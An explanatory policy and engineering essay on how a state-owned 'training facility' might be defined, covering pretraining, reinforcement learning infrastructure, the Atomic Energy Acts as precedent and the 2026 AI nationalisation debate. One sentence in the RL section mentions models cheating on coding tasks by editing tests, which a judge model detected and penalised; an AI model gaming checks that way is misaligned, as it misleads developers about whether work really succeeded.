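# What counts as an AI training facility when models learn by reinforcement learning and reason at inference time

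## What is a training facility, and why would a state want to own one?

A few companies make frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. They do much of this work on clusters, which are halls of specialised chips connected tightly enough to work on a single job. In 2026, it became an active political question whether governments should take some of this into public ownership. Under one seemingly modest version of the idea, the state would own the largest training clusters, while the many ordinary data centers where companies run finished models for customers would stay private.

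A training facility is a site that a law or an ownership scheme would treat as making frontier models. Suppose a state owned every cluster used to pretrain frontier models (pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training) and nothing else. It would control the frontier if it could decide who may build a model as good as the best ones, and on what terms. Whether it could depends on where a model gets its capability, and therefore on what counts as a training facility.

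### From weights to answers

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in a file. Running the model requires only that file and enough chips.

Pretraining largely determines the model's weights. The developer starts with random weights, feeds the model trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and has it predict each next token. If the model assigns too little probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", the training program adjusts the weights so that it will assign a little more next time. The resulting model, called the base model, has learned a great deal but mostly just continues text. If given an exam question, it may well write the next question instead of answering.

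All training after that is post-training. Some of it is fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. A growing part is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developer changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, the model might write sixteen programs for an exercise with automatic tests. If three pass, the update makes programs like those three more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and a developer can use different chips to produce the rollouts and to compute the updates.

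Inference is running a model to produce output without changing its weights. A model performs inference when it translates a letter for a customer. It also does so when it writes a rollout for a developer to use in reinforcement learning, which complicates the meaning of "training."

Developers and customers can also get better answers from a finished model, without changing its weights, by using more computation on a question. This extra computation is called test-time compute. The model may write twenty thousand tokens of working before answering a maths problem, or attempt a proof a hundred times and return the one that a proof checker accepts.

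### Why pretraining ends up in one big building

At each step of pretraining, the developer splits a batch of text across thousands of chips. The chips run their shares of the text through the model and work out a gradient, which gives the direction and distance to move each weight so that the model's guesses improve. They then pool their gradients, apply the same change everywhere, and start on the next batch. For a model with 100 billion weights, the gradient is a list of 100 billion numbers, about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the run can't properly move on until the chips have exchanged it. If the links between chips are slow, very expensive hardware sits idle. Developers have therefore strongly preferred to keep all the chips close together, though physics doesn't require it.

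A training facility is also very conspicuous because it needs so much power. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, with a substantial portion used to train several of the world's most capable models. In *Special Compute Zones*, the think tank IFP plans for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. IFP also points out that a training cluster can be built wherever power is available, which gives a government some choice about where to put one.

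A company has much less need for a single site when serving customers than when training a model. Customers' questions are independent of each other, so two groups of chips a continent apart can answer them without exchanging data.

How much computation goes into each activity is something one can estimate on the back of an envelope. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Running one token through a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. (A parameter is a weight, and the active ones are those the model uses on a given token, since many models send each token through only part of the network.) Training on a token takes about 6, because after this forward pass the chips must work backwards through the model to get the gradient, at roughly twice the cost. Hence two rules of thumb:

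- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- generation compute ≈ 2 × N × T

Here N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens, and T the number of tokens the model generates. With 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, pretraining takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or sixty billion times less. Once the model has generated 60 trillion tokens, three times as many as it trained on, answering users has taken as much computation as pretraining.

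Both rules are rough. They leave out the extra computation that attention requires on very long texts, and they count arithmetic, not time. A chip that generates text token by token spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so a job can use many GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip occupied for one hour) but few FLOP. A legal threshold in FLOP would therefore cover different jobs from one in GPU-hours.

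### The atomic precedent

The United States has a precedent for state ownership of plants that make a dangerous product. Section 4 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, passed a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, made it unlawful for any person to own a facility for producing fissionable material. The Act made a new Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of all such facilities on behalf of the United States. The only exception was for facilities that were useful for research and that, in the Commission's opinion, could not produce enough material for an atomic weapon within a reasonable time. Congress therefore defined the state's monopoly by what a plant could produce, not by its size or what its operator called it.

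The Commission could still hire private firms to produce material in government facilities. The firms had to make reports, submit to frequent inspection, follow the Commission's security rules and get permission before subcontracting. Except for research, anyone who wanted to manufacture or acquire a production facility needed a licence.

In section 5, Congress also gave the Commission title to all fissionable material under American jurisdiction, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, whether it already existed or was produced later. This included material that a private laboratory had lawfully made in its own research, for which the laboratory received just compensation. The Commission could distribute material for research, medical therapy or a licensed use, but it could not give any applicant enough for a bomb, and it had to take material back from anyone who misused it. Congress controlled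 uranium and thorium ore less strictly. The ore could stay in private hands, but a person needed a licence to transfer it once it was out of the ground, unless the quantity was unimportant.

Eight years later, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private ownership of nuclear plants but kept the nuclear material they used and produced under government ownership. Section 41 keeps the Commission as the exclusive owner of production facilities, except those it licenses. Section 52 reserves to the United States title to all "special nuclear material", the new term for much the same substances, and section 53 makes that title a condition of every licence to hold such material. A power company could thus own a reactor while the government owned the enriched fuel inside it, charged for its use, and paid a fair price for any new material the reactor made.

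In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress distinguished production facilities, which can make special nuclear material, from utilization facilities, which can use it. Both definitions covered only equipment that could make or use the material in quantities that matter to national security or in a way that affects public safety. An AI statute that took over training but left inference alone would need a similar distinction. The Atomic Energy Commission had the advantage of being able to decide by rule which equipment belonged in each category.

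Compulsory government ownership of nuclear material did not last either. A 1964 law repealed section 52 and extinguished the rights that rested on it alone (Counsel Stack, *42 U.S.C. § 2072*). The same law left intact the government's existing regulatory authority over nuclear materials and the facilities that produce and use them, in a provision reprinted by CustomsMobile. The code also still requires state ownership of production facilities, except licensed ones (Counsel Stack, *Production facilities*).

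Model weights may or may not compare well with plutonium, but a government that took the pretraining clusters and left the weights with the companies would be copying only half of the 1946 scheme, the half that Congress relaxed first.

### Who wants the state to own what

The 2026 debate has mostly been about owning shares in companies, and far less about owning buildings. The security case for a larger state role is somewhat older. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes frontier research as open to espionage and sabotage, and reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas.) Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not go as far as proposing a government project, but said in early 2026 that he had long thought it might be better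 if building AGI were one. He added, as Futurism quotes him, that "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He was answering questions on the platform X, and according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, he had sensed the threat of nationalization behind many of them.

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50 percent stake in the large AI companies. His plan includes board seats to give the public a say in the technology's direction, as well as dividends, according to Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry's power problem*. Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership in principle but could not accept 50 percent (Euronews, 2026). The Trump administration was meanwhile considering stakes of its own. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cited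 reports that OpenAI might donate equity to the government, which would go into a fund that shares profits with Americans.

The terms of such a stake determine whether it gives the state any control. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues for small holdings of 1, 2 or 5 percent. A separate public fund would hold the shares passively, with its voting rights capped or suspended, and the government would get no special power over what models produce. He worries that a state with money in a company will hesitate to investigate it, and that no government can credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firewalls between the roles. A state that owned the clusters would also be the companies' landlord. By design, Kalash's fund would give citizens a return but give the government no say over any training run.

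Others think a state should seek the money and the control separately. Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argues that a fund that depends on AI profits will be reluctant to restrain the companies that earn them. He would tax the companies and have public institutions develop and operate their own models.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership, which he treats as "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he treats as "soft". He argues that in either case officials end up deciding which firms and technical solutions deserve support. He thinks the way to find out which ideas work is to let companies try them in the market, and that broad taxes or generally applicable rules can deal with the risks. Fortune (2026)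 quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, warning that direct government ownership and control could leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system. By contrast, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs.

A smaller group of proposals deals more directly with computing hardware. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, invokes the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that took charge of dams and power in the American South, and reports calls for a larger government role in managing computing capacity. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's definition of "public AI", quoted in Lockwood's notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, includes publicly owned cloud infrastructure. The AI Now Institute, in *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development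 on Federal Land and Waters*, argues that Congress can require data centers on public land that draw on aquifers or transmission lines to comply with state and local permitting rules. In October, Inc. Russia, citing a report by The Information, described three futures that Altman had outlined to his staff. In one, a single developer grows so strong through self-improving AI that it cuts off other developers' access to computing power, which would let a company, rather than a state, control the frontier through compute. Altman reportedly raised this scenario only for completeness.

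The proposal closest to treating AI like atomic energy came from Charles Jennings, a former AI executive. In a 2023 Politico essay, available as Portside's *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, he called for nationalizing the "nuclear reactors" of AI, by which he meant the most advanced models, not the sites that train them. Ufberg's *What AI nationalization could really look like* reports that Jennings now favours expert review of the most powerful models before release, with companies keeping ownership, much as drug makers do. OODA Loop describes and rejects an Atomic Energy Commission model, in which the federal government would own the infrastructure and private companies would operate it.

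### Owning the clusters and nothing else

Nobody in this debate seems to have proposed that the state own only the frontier training clusters, though a less prominent proposal may well do so. The position can be built from parts of other proposals. The state would own every training cluster above some size. Companies would pretrain their models there under contract, as private operators ran the Commission's plants after 1946. A public board would decide which runs go ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would give a board of technical experts legal authority over the training of new models, inside a single government-led project. Weights, products and ordinary data centers would remain private.

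There are good arguments for the state owning the clusters rather than the companies. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Ufberg that buying the companies outright is implausible, because they now cost so much and because the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. Clusters would still be expensive, but the state would not have to take on a payroll, product line or research agenda. Companies could keep competing over methods and applications, which answers some of Thierer's objection, though officials who ration time on the clusters would still be picking winners. Refusing access would also be easier to enforce than a rule, because a company can break a rule and argue about it in court for years, but it cannot do a training run without a cluster.

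The case for state ownership is weakest where it assumes that whatever makes a model a frontier model happens inside the state's buildings. A company that has finished pretraining can leave the state's cluster with the base model on a set of disks. RL comes afterwards, and much of it consists of running the model, which ordinary data centers do all day. Test-time compute is used later still, on whatever machines serve the customer. The board in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would also rule on expanding a system's permissions, but owning a training cluster does not give the state that power. If the base model accounts for nearly all of the capability, the state can block new frontier models by refusing access to its cluster. If RL on private machines can bring an older or smaller base model most of the way to the frontier, the state controls only the first stage, and a company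 that already has a good base model can do without the cluster for some time.

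## How does a reinforcement-learning run divide its work?

A reinforcement-learning run needs AI chips for two jobs. One group of chips, the rollout fleet, runs the current model to produce rollouts. A more tightly connected group, the trainer, uses those rollouts to compute changes to the weights. If the tasks involve tools, the developer also needs ordinary servers where the model's commands can run safely. Only the trainer works much like a pretraining cluster, so a state that owned every such cluster would have only one part of the hardware for an RL run, and perhaps not the largest part.

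Few developers publish how they divide their chips, but Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives chip counts and running times for both the pretraining and the RL of Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Beam isn't the most capable model of its day, and a closed developer may well use other proportions. Still, Reflection believes its RL run was one of the largest by any open developer.

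### One step of the loop

A common RL algorithm for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) calls this kind of RL "inference heavy" because the model makes anywhere from a few to hundreds of attempts at each question. Reflection trained Beam with a similar method.

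A step starts with a batch of tasks. The developer sends each task to the rollout fleet several times, say sixteen. The model picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the sixteen attempts differ.

In many tasks the model also uses tools. For example, a model fixing a program might write a command to run the program's tests. A sandbox, an isolated, disposable computing environment, executes the command and returns the output, and the model continues from there. Most such environments run on servers without AI chips, according to Patel and AJ. Beam's sandboxes were spread over more than 20 clusters in four regions, and Reflection could add to them without changing the trainer.

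A program or another model scores each completed attempt. In Beam's programming-contest tasks, a solution scored 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Office work such as reports and spreadsheets has no test to run, so a judge model checked the files against a list of criteria. A judge model also examined software and terminal solutions that had passed their tests, and if it found cheating, such as editing the tests, the attempt lost its credit. Scoring can therefore require more inference, on chips that neither produce rollouts nor update weights.

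The scores then have to become instructions for changing the weights. GRPO compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same task. If a group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is, in the usual form:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. If three of sixteen programs pass, the mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.39. Each passing program gets an advantage of about +2.1 and each failing one about −0.5. A success therefore counts for more on a hard task than on an easy one. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although generating it took just as long as generating a mixed one. Developers work hard to avoid tasks that produce such uniform results. Reflection started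 with several million tasks and kept nearly one million for the final run, partly by removing those that the model would almost always or almost never solve.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), typically uses a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward, which saves memory but requires several rollouts per task. Patel and AJ expected the large laboratories to keep using variants of PPO, so some frontier runs may not use GRPO.

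Next, the trainer runs the finished rollouts forwards and backwards through the model, much as in pretraining. For each token, it computes the weight change that would make the token more likely, then multiplies that change by the rollout's advantage. A negative advantage therefore makes the token less likely. Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, including tokens in mistaken steps of an attempt that eventually succeeded. It takes many rollouts for these errors in assigning credit to average out.

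Finally, the rollout fleet receives the new weights, and the cycle starts again. Beam's generation servers copied the weights from the trainer's memory and passed them on to one another. Reflection says an update takes 12 seconds.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In a synchronous run, the model generates a full batch of rollouts, then stops while the trainer updates the weights. Generation then restarts with the updated model. The advantage is that every rollout comes from the exact model the trainer is about to change.

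The disadvantage is idle hardware. Gage (2025), in *Maximizing generation efficiency during RL training*, describes a training step of a minute and a half that has to wait for ten minutes or more of generation. Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Laminar*, found that generation took up to 83.1 percent of execution time in reasoning tasks, which they attribute to a small number of very long rollouts. In some tasks, the longest 1 percent of rollouts are at least ten times as long as the median, and most of the fleet is idle once the others have finished. Adding chips barely helps, because a model has to generate the tokens in each rollout one after another.

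Tool use makes the delays worse. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2 percent took more than an hour. In about one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. A synchronous run would have left thousands of chips idle until it finished.

A developer that trains synchronously can use the same chips to generate rollouts and to train the model. According to Gage, the Chinese company Moonshot AI switched one cluster back and forth between the two jobs for its very large Kimi K2 model, which needed at least 256 chips just to fit in memory. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports two small-scale runs, one that used 24 chips for both jobs in turn and one that assigned 12 to rollouts and 12 to training. When the chips are shared, there is no separate rollout fleet, and the same machines serve as a training cluster and, a few minutes later,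 as an inference cluster.

In an asynchronous run, the rollout fleet generates continuously while the trainer works on rollouts that have already finished. Neither has to stop for the other, but by the time a rollout reaches the trainer, the weights have usually changed. Staleness is the number of updates by which the copy of the model that produced the rollout lags behind the trainer's. *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous RL system, writes the usual limit as:

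v(θ) − v(w_i) ≤ K

Here v(θ) is the version number of the model in training, v(w_i) is the version number of the model that produced rollout i, and K is the largest gap allowed between the two. If the trainer is at version 40 and K is 8, it can use rollouts from version 32 or later.

Staleness matters because the trainer learns from attempts that the current model might not make. The standard correction is an importance ratio, which divides a token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that generated it. If the old model gave a token a 2 percent chance and the current one gives it 4 percent, the ratio is 2, and the token counts double. When an algorithm multiplies these ratios over a whole rollout, the product can become extreme. If each of 10,000 tokens has become only 0.1 percent more likely, the combined ratio is about 22,000, and that one rollout can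 dominate the update. According to *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), stale rollouts make the estimated gradient noisier in this way. Developers usually clip the ratios to a narrow range, but the paper shows that clipping each rollout's ratio separately introduces a bias that persists even with very large groups.

How much staleness a run can tolerate has to be found by experiment. *GAC* (2026) reports that large staleness destabilises GRPO-style training. Gage cites ScaleRL, a study by academics and researchers at Meta, in which allowing rollouts up to about eight steps old had little effect on performance and made much better use of the hardware. Sampled tokens in Beam's run averaged five versions old. Reflection set no hard limit on their age, but it controlled how many rollouts were under way and discarded those that overran a deadline.

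Researchers also disagree somewhat about what to do with a rollout that is half finished when new weights arrive. Sheng and colleagues let each rollout finish on the version it started with. In their experiments, mixing versions within a rollout slowed the model's learning. Reflection's servers switched to the new weights mid-rollout and recorded which version had produced each token. Training stayed stable, and the trainer and the generating model continued to assign similar probabilities to tokens. This shows that mixing versions can work at scale, though the model might have learned faster without it.

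It isn't clear how much of the industry has gone asynchronous. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) still describes most large-scale RL on language models as synchronous, whereas *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, from October, says that modern systems are increasingly asynchronous. The asynchronous design is the harder case for defining a training facility, because most of the chips in a run can spend weeks doing only inference.

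### Why generation needs so many chips

Training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as generating it, by the rules of thumb for counting computation. The rollout fleet should therefore do about a quarter of the arithmetic, but it had about four-fifths of the chips in Beam's RL run. Gage says generation uses as much as 90 percent of the chips in an RL run at many top laboratories, though he gives no source.

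The explanation is the time that chips spend fetching weights from memory. Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters take up 46.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. If one chip held them all and could read 8 terabytes a second, roughly the speed of the NVIDIA GB300 chips that Reflection used, it would take about 6 milliseconds to read them once. The arithmetic for one token, 46.8 billion FLOP, would take about 0.02 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. A chip generating a single rollout would therefore spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for data from memory.

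The obvious remedy is to generate many rollouts at once, so that the chip can use each weight it fetches for all of them. Sheng and colleagues point out that a chip can produce the next token for 64 rollouts in nearly the same time as for fewer than eight. But the chip must also store and repeatedly read the intermediate results for all the earlier text in each rollout (the KV cache), and these soon fill the memory when rollouts are long. Beam also sends each token through only 8 of the 256 expert sub-networks in most of its layers. Different rollouts may need different experts, so the chips have to fetch more weights as the number of rollouts grows. At the run's full size, about 110,000 rollouts were in progress at once, or only about 13 for each generation chip, and some of them would have been waiting for a tool.

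The trainer's work is much easier to do in parallel, because every token in a finished rollout is already known. The chips can process thousands of tokens together each time they fetch a weight, so training speed depends mainly on how fast they can calculate.

The trainer needs better connections than the generation servers because its chips have to combine their gradients before they can change the weights, as in pretraining. They also store much more than the weights. A full checkpoint of Beam's RL run, which is a saved copy from which training can restart, was 14.5 terabytes, while the finished weights come to about 1 terabyte at two bytes per weight. Rollouts don't depend on one another as the trainer's chips do, so Reflection could replace a failed generation server while the trainer carried on, but a failure in the trainer meant restarting the whole job from a checkpoint.

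### Beam counted in GPU-hours and in FLOP

Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. The RL run used about 10,500 chips of the same type for about four weeks. Multiplying chips by hours gives:

- pretraining: 6,144 × 21.9 × 24 ≈ 3.2 million GPU-hours
- RL: 10,500 × 28 × 24 ≈ 7.1 million GPU-hours

RL used more than twice as much chip time as pretraining. The RL total covers the main run but excludes earlier trials, the later stage that merged Beam with a separately trained safety model, the sandboxes' ordinary processors, and possibly the chips for the judge model. The pretraining total excludes about four days of intermediate training on longer texts.

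During the RL run, there were between 3.9 and 5.4 inference chips for each training chip. If the total stayed near 10,500 chips, roughly 1,600 to 2,100 of them were used for training. Reflection reports that the largest configuration had 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for inference. Over four weeks at that size, the inference chips alone would use about 5.8 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for pretraining. The training chips would use about 1.3 million.

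Reflection normally used 64 chips in each rack, so the pretraining run would have filled 96 racks and the largest RL trainer 30. A state that looked only for clusters as large as the one that pretrained Beam would miss the RL trainer. If it also counted the rollout fleet, it would find an installation larger than the pretraining cluster, with most of the installation's chips running the model rather than updating it.

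The ranking may well be different in FLOP. Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about:

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

RL takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it, so it would match pretraining compute at about 17.9 trillion tokens. Over 100 million rollouts, that is about 180,000 tokens per rollout, the length of a long book. Reflection says the four-week run produced over 100 million rollouts, but elsewhere it reports over 80 million for the production jobs and reaches 100 million only by adding trials and the later merging stage. With 80 million rollouts, each would have to average about 220,000 tokens for RL to match pretraining.

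Beam's median rollout probably wasn't 180,000 tokens long. To produce that many in 12 minutes, the model would have to write 250 tokens a second without pausing to use a tool. Reflection used speeds of 50 and 100 tokens a second per user when it compared versions of the finished model. The average could still be well above the median, because a few rollouts ran for hours.

The size of the trainer gives a better check on the average rollout length. To train on 17.9 trillion tokens in four weeks, 1,920 chips would have to run continuously at about 24 percent of their peak speed. Pretraining, which is easier to run efficiently, reached 21 percent when it ran smoothly. The intermediate training on longer texts reached only 13.7 percent at one length and 7.7 percent at a much greater one. If the RL trainer also ran at about 7.7 to 13.7 percent, the average rollout had between 57,000 and 102,000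 tokens, and RL took between 1.1 and 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a third to just over half as much as pretraining.

That estimate is probably too low, because 8 FLOP per parameter leaves out some of the work. To save memory, the RL trainer discarded intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, which adds about 2 FLOP. The rollout fleet also had to process text it hadn't generated, such as tool output, and reprocess earlier parts of a rollout after a weight update. For much of the run, these input tokens outnumbered the generated ones. Counting one input token for each generated token adds another 2 FLOP. At 12 FLOP per parameter, the break-even length falls to about 120,000 tokens, and the estimate for RL rises to between 1.6 and 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Work on rollouts that missed their deadlines and the extra computation for attention over long texts would add a little more.

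| | Pretraining | Main RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,144 | about 10,500 |
| Duration | 21.9 days | about 28 days |
| GPU-hours | 3.2 million | 7.1 million |
| FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | probably 1 to 3 × 10²⁴ |

The two measures can disagree because the chips did much less arithmetic per hour during RL. Pretraining averaged about 13 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic rate over all its GPU-hours, including interruptions. RL would have needed just under 6 percent to match pretraining's total FLOP, and it probably achieved less. RL would therefore count as the larger part of making Beam under a rule based on chip time, but pretraining probably would under a rule based on arithmetic.

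## Can commercial serving fleets in many places do the training?

Commercial serving fleets can do most of the inference in an RL run, even from another continent, but they can't yet replace the trainer, which updates the model. In early 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updated a coding model on one central cluster while chips in the United States and Europe produced the rollouts. Some of the chips in that run normally served Cursor's customers. If a state had owned only the central cluster, it could have stopped the updates, but the rollout fleet would still have been privately owned.

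### What has to cross the network

In pretraining, the chips have to combine their gradients at every step. A link of 10 gigabits per second, which is fast for an office but very slow for a training cluster, would take about 160 seconds per step to carry the 200-gigabyte gradient of a model with 100 billion weights.

A rollout fleet needs much less from the network. It receives new weights and sends back finished rollouts with their scores. A rollout of 50,000 tokens comes to about 400 kilobytes if each token and its probability take four bytes each. Some developers also send back a record of which expert sub-networks the model used for each token. With 60 layers, eight experts per layer and two bytes per entry, the record for the same rollout would be about 48 megabytes. The fleet can still send each rollout as soon as the model finishes it, and no other chip has to stop during the transfer.

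In *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, Jiang (2026) uses the term serving "island" for the part that can move, a group of chips that together run one version of the model. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips within an island still need fast links to each other, but the islands never have to combine their results. Jiang has a commercial interest in the idea because he works for Modal, a cloud company with its own software for running rollouts this way. Still, the underlying point is hardly in dispute, because rollouts don't depend on one another.

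Delivering the new weights is the difficult part. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte, and the trainer may produce a new version every few minutes. If a developer had to send the whole model abroad each time, the fleet would either use badly outdated weights or need an extremely expensive connection.

### Sending only the weights that changed

Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, sends its rollout fleets a delta instead, which is a compressed list of the weights that have changed since the last version. In its example, the full checkpoint takes up 1,024 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) and the average delta 20.3 GiB, or about 2 percent as much. Since a GiB contains 8.59 gigabits, the transfers over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take:

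- full checkpoint: 1,024 × 8.59 ÷ 10 ≈ 880 seconds, or about 15 minutes
- average delta: 20.3 × 8.59 ÷ 10 ≈ 17 seconds

These times assume that the developer can use the whole link, and they exclude the time needed to compress the delta, unpack it and load the result. Fireworks says that a new version reaches clusters around the world within a few minutes. It also sends a full checkpoint from time to time, so that a cluster can join or recover without replaying every change since the start. It reports about 94 percent less traffic over 50 steps than sending the full model every time would have required, which is consistent with sending two full checkpoints and 48 deltas.

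The deltas are small because of rounding. The trainer stores each weight at 32-bit precision, but the fleet runs the model on a rounded copy. A common 16-bit format, BF16, has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so neighbouring values near 0.1 are about 0.0005 apart. At a typical learning rate for RL (the setting that controls the size of each update), one update moves a weight by roughly 0.000003, so a weight near 0.1 would need about 160 updates in the same direction to reach the next rounded value. Even if the trainer adjusted every weight of this size in a single step, only about one in 160 would change in the rounded copy.

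The trainer accumulates small weight changes in its own precise copy and sends a weight when its rounded value changes. After applying the delta, the fleet has the same model, bit for bit, as if it had received the full checkpoint.

Fireworks sells this service, so evidence from other sources is useful. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models from three families, with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and compared the rounded weights after every update. About 99 percent of the weights stayed the same at each step, and the share never fell below 98 percent. Gradients were non-zero for about 99 percent of the weights, which supports rounding as the explanation. More than 98 percent of the weights were still identical between versions eight steps apart. They also ran RL on 7-billion-weight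 models over the public internet, where the average update was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes.

That study covers only fairly small models, and the researchers have their own delta method to promote. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports similar results at much larger scale, with 60 to 101 times less traffic for models of 8 to 671 billion weights. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) lists several other systems that send only changed weights. Fireworks' figure looks ordinary because so many teams get small deltas.

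The main uncertainty is whether the effect depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Miahi and Belilovsky explain their result for Adam, the usual optimizer, which keeps the size of each change close to the learning rate. In their experiments, learning rates high enough to weaken the effect substantially also tended to destabilise training. Jiang notes that some developers have adopted a different optimizer, Muon, for post-training, and that nobody has yet established whether its updates are as sparse. Less sparse updates would mean larger deltas, but even at ten times the size of Fireworks' average, each would take only about three minutes to send over the same link.

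### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the largest well-documented case. Composer 2 is a coding model that has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor started from an open model by Moonshot AI, pretrained it further on code, and then ran RL on simulated programming sessions.

The RL system had separate services for training, inference, sandboxes and evaluation. Its AI chips were in three regions and its ordinary processors in four. The ordinary processors ran the sandboxes, each a small virtual machine in which the model could edit a codebase, run commands and use a browser. One sandbox cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second.

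Cursor hired Fireworks to run the inference on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, the trainer uploaded a delta to S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. Each inference cluster downloaded the delta and rebuilt the new model by itself, so none of them needed a direct connection to the training cluster. The training job also kept going when the inference or sandbox services failed partly or completely.

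In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with engineers from both companies, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said that a training step took 5 to 15 minutes. A delta usually reached the other clusters in under a minute, and the inference servers paused for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights. Cursor's report puts the deltas at "a handful of gigabytes", while Dzhulgakov said they might be a twentieth the size of the full model, or about 50 gigabytes. Either size is small enough to send within a training step, since 50 gigabytes takes 40 seconds over a 10-gigabit link.

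Cursor spread out the run mainly because large clusters are hard to find. Dzhulgakov said a cluster twice the size of the one Composer used would have been significantly harder to find. The inference chips, by contrast, could be in smaller groups and of different types and generations. Federico Cassano, who led the research, said the run used four clusters. Fireworks quotes him on another occasion as saying three and sometimes four, which would explain why Cursor's report mentions only three regions with AI chips.

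Some of the chips came from Cursor's own serving fleet, which was then running an earlier model, Composer 1.5. When few customers were using it, Cassano said, "we just grabbed some inference GPUs" for the Composer 2 run. Cursor could therefore use the same chips to answer customers' requests at busy times and produce rollouts at quiet ones, without rewiring a building or installing new hardware.

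All the weight updates still took place in one cluster. "We can't do a global training cluster," Cassano said. The share of a run's chips outside that cluster depends on how efficiently the developer can generate rollouts. Beam, the open model that Reflection trained, needed four or five inference chips for each training chip. Cassano thinks ratios this high result from poorly optimised inference software. In theory, he said, a run needs only one inference chip for every three training chips, because generating a token takes a third of the arithmetic of training on it. That would require inference chips to calculate at full speed, and Beam's ran far below it. If inference software improves as much as Cassano hopes, the owner of the training cluster will own a larger share of the chips used in future runs.

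The finished model, Composer 2, was close to the best coding models of its day. On Cursor's own benchmark, it scored 61.3, compared with 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Cursor measured 61.7 for Composer 2 and 66.5 for GPT-5.4, although OpenAI reported 75.1 for GPT-5.4. Composer 2 is much more specialised than either competitor, and RL was only part of its training. Still, generating its rollouts in clusters on two continents evidently didn't prevent it from reaching similar scores.

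### Volunteers' machines and gaming cards

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, had tried a more open arrangement a year earlier. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), it let strangers contribute chips to the rollout fleet of a 32-billion-weight model. The contributed machines varied in speed, and some were full servers of data-center chips. A trusted central cluster updated the weights and sent each new version of the whole model, 62 gigabytes, through relay servers. Each transfer took 14 minutes on average. The trainer avoided waiting by using rollouts generated with weights at least two steps old.

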